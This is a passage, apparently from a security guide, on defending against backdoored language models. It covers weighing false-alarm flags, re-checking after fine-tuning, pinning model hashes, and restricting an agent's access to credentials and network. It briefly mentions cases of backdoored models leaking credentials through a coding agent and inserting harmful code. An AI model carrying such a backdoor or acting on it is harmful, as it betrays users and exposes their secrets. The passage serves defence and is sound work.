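Because most flags are false alarms when tampering is rare, one abnormal score doesn't justify accusing a publisher, but it may justify choosing another model. A hub that removes a model that hasn't been tampered with harms its maker, while a company that switches to the official release may lose only some time. siliconsandstudio recommends that companies measure how quickly they could replace a model. A company that can switch with little disruption can use a stricter threshold.

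The organisation should repeat the relevant checks after it quantises or fine-tunes the model, and whenever it installs a new version. Microsoft and NVIDIA also advise watching for changes to the repository that distributes a model. If the organisation pins its systems to one recorded hash, they cannot pick up such a change without a deliberate update.

The last step is to limit what the model can do in use, which helps even if every test has missed the backdoor. ProjectDiscovery's model could leak credentials only because the coding agent could read them and send them out. An agent that had no access to credentials, or could connect only to approved addresses, could have leaked much less. These limits would not have stopped Paxton-Fear's backdoor, because the harm was in the code the user had asked for. Someone has to review that code before it runs to catch the problem.
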